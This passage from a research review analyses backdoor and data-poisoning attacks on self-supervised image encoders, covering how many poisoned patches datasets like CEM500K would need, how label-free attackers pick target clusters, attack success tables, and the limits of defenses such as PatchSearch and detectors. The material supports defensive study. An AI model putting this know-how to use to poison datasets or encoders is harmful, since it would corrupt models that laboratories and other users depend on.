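Published hashes would save users the second download, but the archive record for CEM1.5M lists none. EMPIAR gives depositors a script that compares hashes, but it is meant to confirm that an upload arrived intact. *MitoEM 2.0* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that publishing hashes is feasible in this field. Its labeled dataset, which Narayan helped produce, comes with checksums for its files.

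The pretrained encoders need the same care. An attacker could alter an encoder and repost it without poisoning any images, so inspecting the official images would not reveal the problem.

### Five hundred patches

An attacker needs far fewer poisoned images to reach a given poison rate in a small dataset. But a small dataset is also much easier to inspect than a large one such as JFT-300M.

| | CEM500K | JFT-300M |
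|---|---|---|
| Images needed for a poison rate of 0.1% | 500 | 300,000 |
| Poison rate if an attacker plants 300 images | 0.06% | 0.0001% |
| Eight-hour days to view every image for one second | 17 | 10,400 |

One contributor could easily supply 500 patches. An average project contributed about 4,900, or 1% of CEM500K. Take a volume measuring 1,000 pixels in each direction. Each slice gives 16 whole patches, and slicing along three axes gives 3,000 slices, so the volume starts with 48,000 patches. If they survive at the average rate for the whole pipeline, about 4,500 remain:

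$$48{,}000 \times \frac{496{,}544}{5{,}300{,}000} \approx 4{,}500$$

That would be a poison rate of 0.9% from one upload. The rate would be higher for a volume full of varied structures and lower for one with large blank areas. In CEM1.5M, which has three times as many images, an average source supplies about 2,450 images, or 0.15%, so a single contributor could still reach 0.1%.

A source's size before curation doesn't reliably predict its share afterward. Conrad and Narayan included their benchmark images in the collection and put them at less than 0.1% of the dataset in one passage and about 5% of CEM500K in another. These can't both be counts of patches, because 5% of the finished set is about 25,000 patches, more than the 5,300 that make up 0.1% of the raw set. The lower figure may refer to file size, in which case images that took up very little disk space supplied about one in 20 of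 the final patches.

It's less clear that a small dataset makes each planted image more powerful. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, the number of marked pictures mattered more than their share of the data. Their method relied on captions, which CEM500K doesn't have, so it would not work here directly. But if the number matters more here too, an attacker gains little from the smaller total. The attacker gains instead because it is easier to get several hundred images in at once, which on the web would usually take many pages or accounts.

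Training on the same patches repeatedly could add to the effect. Conrad and Narayan trained their released encoder on CEM500K for 200 passes, using different crops of each patch, so 500 planted patches would give it 100,000 chances to learn the mark. Their experiments don't show whether repeating a few hundred patches would teach a backdoor as well as using a larger number of different ones.

The small size also helps the defender. At one second per image, one person could look through all of CEM500K in less than a month, though faint marks would be easy to miss at that speed. Checking by source is quicker. The dataset includes a table listing each image's source experiment, publication, organism and tissue, so a user can start with projects that have no publication or an unfamiliar origin. If a project looks suspicious, the user can delete all of its images and repeat the pretraining, which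 took Conrad and Narayan four days.

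## Backdoors planted in images without using any labels

The attacks on CLIP-style models rely on false captions, so they don't work on datasets such as CEM500K, whose images have no captions. Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in uncaptioned images without knowing what the images show. The attacker stamps the same small patch on some of the images in a public dataset, then reposts the dataset. Wang and colleagues tested this on two sets of ordinary photographs, not on CEM500K.

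### How a patch becomes a feature

SimCLR and several similar methods use a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. It falls as the two views of a picture become more similar to each other and less similar to the other views in the batch.

Take a batch of two pictures, which gives four views, and let the constant $\tau$, called the temperature, be 0.5. Suppose one view has a similarity of 0.5 with its partner and 0.1 with each view of the other picture. Dividing these by $\tau$ gives 1.0 and 0.2, so the loss is

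$$-\log \frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{1.0} + 2e^{0.2}} \approx 0.64$$

Now stamp a patch on the first picture, and suppose that both of its views include the patch. An encoder that detects the patch can give these views more similar outputs. If their similarity rises to 0.9, the loss falls to

$$-\log \frac{e^{1.8}}{e^{1.8} + 2e^{0.2}} \approx 0.34$$

Training lowers the loss, so it favors detecting the patch. Detecting the patch lowers the loss only if the patch is rare. If the other picture had the patch too, all the similarities might rise to 0.9, and the loss would be $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, higher than if the encoder had ignored the patch. When 0.6% of images are poisoned, a batch of 256 pictures has only one or two with the patch on average, so the patch helps the encoder match views.

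Whether the encoder produces dog-like output for a patched panda depends on which pictures the attacker stamps. Training crops each picture at random, so one view of a patched dog photograph may show the patch and the other the dog's head. The loss pulls the outputs for the two views together, so the patch comes to produce numbers similar to those for a dog. This effect builds up if all the patched pictures show dogs, but largely cancels out if they show a hundred different things. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes this pairing of trigger and object as the principle behind the earlier attacks of this kind.

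### How a classifier inherits the backdoor

When a user freezes a pretrained encoder $f$ and trains a linear classifier on top of it, the classifier gives each category $c$ the score

$$\text{score}_c(x) = w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c$$

and picks the category with the highest score. Training sets only the weights $w_c$ and the constants $b_c$.

Suppose the encoder describes each picture with two numbers. Dogs come out near $(1, 0)$ and pandas near $(0, 1)$, so the classifier learns to label a picture "dog" when the first number is larger. If the patch moves a panda from $(0, 1)$ to $(0.9, 0.3)$, the classifier labels it "dog." This can happen even if the labeled pictures are all clean and the person who trained the classifier has never seen the patch.

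The backdoor can also carry over to a task with different categories. Wang and colleagues pretrained an encoder on poisoned photographs from ImageNet-100, which covers 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and used it to classify CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. The patch lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 45.8%. The drop was larger on ImageNet-100 itself, from 61.5% to 19.3%.

### Finding similar pictures without labels

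The attacker needs to stamp the patch on pictures of the same kind of thing. Earlier attacks on self-supervised learning used labels to find such pictures. The attack by Saha and colleagues, for example, poisoned half of the pictures in the target category. But an attacker who reposts a dataset of cell images may not be able to tell one structure from another.

Wang and colleagues solve this with a pretrained encoder, which produces similar numbers for similar images. They tried two ways of using it.

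The clustering method uses K-means, a standard algorithm, to group the pictures by the encoder's output. The attacker picks the smallest group that has enough pictures, because smaller groups tend to be less mixed. But K-means starts from random positions, so the groups can differ considerably between runs. In ten runs on CIFAR-10, it usually found a group dominated by one category, but sometimes only about 20% of the pictures in the chosen group shared a category. The attacker also has to guess how many groups to use. A standard statistical check gave 11 for CIFAR-10, which has 10 categories.

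The contrastive method looks for a tight group of pictures with a clear gap around it. If the attacker wants to poison $M$ pictures, the score of a picture $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{x^+ \in P_x} f(x) \cdot f(x^+) \; - \sum_{x' \in N_x} f(x) \cdot f(x')$$

where $P_x$ is the $M$ pictures most similar to $x$ and $N_x$ is the next $M$. With $M = 2$, a picture whose nearest neighbors have similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 scores 1.2. One with 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 scores only 0.2, because its group has no clear edge. The attacker poisons the group around the picture with the highest score. This method involves no random start, so it gives the same answer every time.

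Wang and colleagues derive the score from information theory. Let $X$ be a picture drawn at random and let $S$ record whether it has the patch. They argue that the attacker should maximize the mutual information $I(X;S)$, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. Taken literally, this can't tell the attacker which pictures to choose. If the dataset has $N$ different pictures and $M$ of them have the patch, then

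$$I(X;S) = \log N - \frac{M}{N}\log M - \frac{N-M}{N}\log(N-M)$$

and this is the same whether the $M$ pictures are all dogs or a random mixture. The useful information comes from the encoder's similarities, which enter when the team approximates $I(X;S)$ with something it can compute. The derivation is therefore best read as a motivation for the score, and the evidence that the score works comes from the experiments.

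### Results on two small datasets

Wang and colleagues used 90% of each training set for pretraining, without labels, and the remaining 10%, with labels, to train a classifier. They poisoned 6% of the pretraining images in CIFAR-10, or about 2,700, and 0.6% in ImageNet-100, or about 700. The patch measured 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and covered 1/36 of the picture on ImageNet-100. All the encoders in the table use ResNet-18, a small network by current standards. The four training methods all train the encoder by comparing altered views of the same picture.

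Without labels, the attacker can't choose which wrong category the patch will trigger. The team therefore found the category the model assigned to the most patched test pictures, and defined attack success as the share of patched pictures from all other categories that the model put in that one. Random guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet-100. All figures in the table are percentages, and the two accuracy columns are for the contrastive choice.

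| Dataset and training method | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Success, random choice | Success, clustering | Success, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 86.4 | 19.6 | 14.9 | 98.8 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo v2 | 87.7 | 41.0 | 9.0 | 44.0 | 62.1 |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 90.2 | 54.9 | 6.1 | 47.9 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Barlow Twins | 85.6 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 44.3 |
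| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 61.5 | 19.3 | 1.2 | 40.3 | 74.5 |
| ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 70.9 | 38.9 | 0.9 | 12.3 | 50.4 |
| ImageNet-100, BYOL | 67.2 | 22.9 | 6.5 | 23.7 | 72.4 |
| ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | 70.1 | 23.2 | 0.9 | 19.8 | 73.9 |

Stamping the patch on random pictures had little effect, as expected from the crop argument. Contrastive selection beat clustering in six of eight comparisons, including all four on ImageNet-100. It also reached 55.0% and 69.8% on ImageNet-100 with two newer training methods, DINO and MoCo v3. Accuracy on pictures without the patch stayed within 0.7 points of accuracy under random poisoning, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

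The clustering results for CIFAR-10 are somewhat better than an attacker should expect. They come from a run in which 86.9% of the chosen images shared a category, which Wang and colleagues elsewhere present as an example of a good run. An attacker without labels can't tell a good run from a bad one. Wang and colleagues also don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

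Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who had labels and used them to pick pictures from a single category. With SimCLR on ImageNet-100, this attack succeeded 75.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for contrastive selection, which uses no labels. The paper puts the gap at under 1%, but on CIFAR-10 the success rates were 95.3% with labels and 88.2% without, a gap of 7 points.

The contrastive choice did well on ImageNet-100 because 99.7% of the pictures it picked came from one category. When the team used only the first half of the score, 38.8% of the chosen pictures shared a category and success fell to 1.8%. With only the second half, the figures were 44.4% and 3.3%. Both of these groups were far better than random, but too mixed for the attack to work well.

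The poison rates also make the attack look smaller than it is, because the patched images were concentrated in one category. ImageNet-100 has 100 categories of about equal size, so 0.6% of its images is about 60% of one category. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so 6% of its images is also about 60% of one category.

### Attacks on a single picture and on labeled data

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) aims only to make a classifier get one chosen picture wrong, without a trigger. For example, an attacker might want a traffic-sign classifier to read a particular photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit. The attacker joins the chosen picture to one from the desired category, so that two random crops of the combined image often show a different picture each. Training then makes the model's outputs for the two pictures more similar.

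This attacker does need some knowledge of the categories, namely 50 example pictures from the desired one. The team poisoned 1% of the pretraining images, and the attack worked in 50% to 90% of trials with encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, depending on the downstream task. These percentages are rough because each is an average of ten trials, usually with one chosen picture each. In one test on the full ImageNet dataset of about 1.3 million pictures, the attack succeeded in 70% of trials. Poisoning 1% of that dataset took around 13,000 pictures.

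Liu and colleagues also turned the method into a backdoor by joining patched pictures to pictures of airplanes. The classifier then classified 96.5% of patched test pictures as airplanes. Unlike Wang and colleagues' backdoor, this one has a target the attacker chose, but the patch was large, covering about a tenth of the picture.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks meant to lower a classifier's accuracy on all inputs. The attacker poisons the small labeled dataset that a user adds after pretraining, while the encoder is trustworthy and stays fixed. The attacker knows the training data, the encoder and the training procedure.

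Researchers added 1,500 poisoned pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000 labeled ones, a rate of 3%. When the pictures could look like anything, accuracy fell by 29.5 points, but the poison looked like colored noise and would be easy to filter out. When the same method had to keep the pictures close to normal, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. A better method lowered accuracy by 6.3 points with an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and by 21.5 points with one pretrained on ImageNet, although in the second case about a tenth of the poisoned pictures had abnormal pixel values.

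These results show that a clean pretraining dataset isn't enough, though they don't show that anyone can poison pretraining data. A laboratory that downloads a safe encoder can still end up with a bad classifier if someone has tampered with the laboratory's labeled examples. Those examples are few enough for a person to check, but checking half a million unlabeled images is harder, and checking billions is impossible.

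### Newer attacks and larger encoders

Image poisoning has become more effective since Wang and colleagues' experiments. Chen, Gui and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of ImageNet-100, about 650 pictures, and reached success rates of 64.8% to 97.1% with four training methods. Like Liu and colleagues, they joined a patched picture to one from the target category, so they needed examples of that category. Their analysis suggests that earlier attacks often failed because the encoder still recognized the original object in a patched picture. Their poisoned pictures also train the encoder to ignore that object when the patch is present.

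They also mainly used ResNet-18. For larger encoders, they fine-tuned existing CLIP and SigLIP models on poisoned image-text pairs and reached success rates of 100% and 99%. A larger encoder can therefore learn such a backdoor in later training, but they did not test how much poison would remain effective among the billions of clean pictures in its original pretraining.

Other recent work on larger encoders assumes a more powerful attacker. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), the attacker alters a finished encoder so that a chatbot built on it describes things that aren't in the picture. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, assume an attacker who controls pretraining and releases the encoder. Both attackers can optimize the backdoor directly, while someone who can only plant pictures depends on training to produce it. Success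 rates from these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how well poisoning a dataset would work.

### What removes the backdoor

Wang and colleagues froze the encoder in their main experiments, but a user with labeled data can instead fine-tune all of it. When they did this with their poisoned SimCLR encoders, the contrastive attack's success rate fell from 88.2% to 70.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.5% to 24.6% on ImageNet-100. They cite earlier work that found the right fine-tuning settings remove almost all backdoors, but they report only one training length per dataset, so other settings might have worked better.

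PatchSearch, a defense designed for self-supervised learning, worked much better. It trains an encoder on the suspect data, uses it to find pictures that seem to contain a trigger patch, deletes them and trains again. On ImageNet-100, this cut the contrastive attack's success rate to 2.4%, close to chance, and left accuracy on normal pictures almost unchanged at 61.4%. Wang and colleagues argue that their backdoor resists PatchSearch better than one built with labels, but the difference in success rate is small, 2.4% compared with 1.7%.

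PatchSearch needs an extra pretraining run and access to the dataset, which someone who downloads only an encoder doesn't have. It also looks for visible patches, while some triggers cover the whole picture. Wang and colleagues tested one such trigger, a faint image of Hello Kitty blended into each poisoned picture, on CIFAR-10, and it succeeded 73.8% of the time with the contrastive choice. They don't report whether PatchSearch would catch it.

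Changing how the encoder learns can also stop these attacks, but at a high price. The joined pictures depend on random cropping, and so does much of what contrastive learning achieves:

| Experiment | Success with cropping | Success without | Accuracy with cropping | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, pretrained on CIFAR-10 | 80% | 10% | 71.5% | 39.1% |
| Chen, Gui and colleagues, ImageNet-100 | 82.3% | 0.9% | 66.1% | 36.1% |

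Few developers would accept that loss to prevent an attack they have no evidence of. Liu and colleagues also trained 100 encoders on small random samples of the data and combined the resulting classifiers' predictions by vote, which stopped the attack but lowered accuracy to 43.1%. Fine-tuning on clean unlabeled images weakened the attack without hurting accuracy, but it required a large collection of them, which the developer lacked.

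Liu and colleagues also tried to find the poison before training. They grouped pictures by their pixel values and removed the most tightly packed groups. This worked unless the attacker cropped the pictures at random before joining them, in which case the method missed nearly all of the poison. Chen, Gui and colleagues found that detectors that did well on CIFAR-10 did much worse on ImageNet-100. One detector, DeDe, fell from 0.87 to 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This suggests that detectors may also do poorly on web-scale collections, whose pictures are larger and more varied still.

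Newer defenses try to help people who have only the encoder. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) proposes a method that needs only the encoder and the picture under test. Chen, Dong and colleagues' defense runs the same picture through the suspect encoder and several trusted ones, and a small model trained on clean pictures checks whether the outputs are consistent. *DEFUSE* (2026) reconstructs a picture from the encoder's output and checks whether it has the same meaning as the original.

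Comparing encoders should work well if only one of them has a backdoor. But Chen, Dong and colleagues suggest using public encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP as trusted references, both of which were trained on images from the web. If the same poisoned images had reached all the encoders, they might give the same wrong answer. The team excludes this case by assuming in its threat model that the reference encoders are clean.

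### A detector tested on a different kind of poison

Gupta and Passerone designed their detector to check a dataset before training. It runs each picture through ImageBind, an existing encoder with 1.2 billion parameters, and a simple classifier then decides whether the picture is normal or poisoned. They trained the classifier on up to 500 pictures from a set that was half normal and half poisoned. The best version classified the rest of that set perfectly, even when trained on only 100 pictures. It also did best of the four versions on larger sets, including two collections of face photographs.

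About half of the 176,200 test images are normal. The rest are adversarial examples, not backdoor poison. They have small pixel changes calculated to make an existing model give a wrong answer. Nearly all of them come from one method, projected gradient descent, which reduced a trained classifier's accuracy from 99.6% to 8.5%. Gupta and Passerone did not train an encoder on the altered images, so there is no evidence that the images would poison one.

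These pictures also look different from the poison in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Projected gradient descent changes pixels all over a picture, in a pattern calculated for that picture, whereas a backdoor puts the same patch on many pictures and leaves the rest of each one untouched. The detector could therefore detect widespread noise very well and still miss a small patch. Gupta and Passerone found that the detector did worse on a subtler kind of adversarial example, though they tested only 100 such examples.

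The even split is also unrealistic. Suppose a dataset has 142 million pictures, as DINOv2's does, and 0.01% of them are poisoned. A detector that caught all the poison and wrongly flagged 1% of clean pictures would flag 14,200 poisoned pictures and about 1.4 million clean ones. A curator could discard them all, since losing 1% of the data would hardly matter. But the flags would do little to help an investigator tell whether an attack had taken place.

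A fairer test would be to mix the poisoned ImageNet-100 images from Wang and colleagues' experiments with clean ones at a poisoning rate of 0.6%, run the detector on the whole set, and remove the images it flags. Researchers could then train an encoder on the remaining images and measure how often the backdoor still works.

### From ImageNet-100 to the three datasets

Wang and colleagues tested their attack on small, tidy datasets, not on Common Crawl, JFT-300M or CEM500K. In their datasets, each picture has one main subject, and the categories were chosen in advance and are about equal in size. Real collections are messier, and this matters differently for each of the three.

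CEM500K is the closest match, since anyone can repost it and its encoder comes from MoCo v2, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues attacked. An attacker could use that encoder to choose the images. But a poison rate of 0.6% would take about 3,000 patches, six times the 500 in the earlier example of a 0.1% rate. The tightest groups might also be patches from the same experiment, which share a microscope and a staining method, rather than patches showing the same structure. The trigger would then make an image look as if it came from a certain laboratory, and the effect on a model that outlines mitochondria is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues tested only models that give a whole picture one label.

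The attacker would need a copy of JFT-300M, which nobody outside Google has. If 0.6% of the images had to be poisoned, the attack would take 1.8 million pictures. But the attack may depend instead on the share of one category that is poisoned. The average JFT category has about 20,500 labels, so 60% of one would be around 12,300 pictures, or 0.004% of the collection. We can't tell from the experiments which is right, because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 differ in number of categories, picture size and poison rate all at once.

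Training on JFT's machine-made labels, as Google's researchers often did, might help or hurt the attacker. When Chen, Gui and colleagues trained an ordinary supervised model on pictures from an earlier attack, the backdoor worked less often than with any of the four self-supervised methods on ImageNet-100 (24.8% of the time), but more often than with any of them on CIFAR-10 (80.9%).

These image results don't apply to language models trained on Common Crawl, because those models don't learn by matching image crops. The experiments with planted documents are much better evidence of how those models could be poisoned.

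The no-label attack also assumes that the attacker reposts a whole dataset. An attacker who only posts pictures online doesn't need a no-label method, because they know what their own pictures show. The methods of Liu and colleagues or Chen, Gui and colleagues suit them better. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could post the joined pictures on social media, and they note that similar composites already appear online. They did not test whether a crawler would collect the pictures or a curator would keep them.

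The number of images such an attacker would need is also uncertain. Chen, Gui and colleagues' attack still succeeded more than half the time at a poison rate of 0.2%, which would be 284,000 images in a collection of 142 million. If the number of poisoned images matters more than their share, as Carlini and Terzis found for images with captions, a few hundred might be enough.
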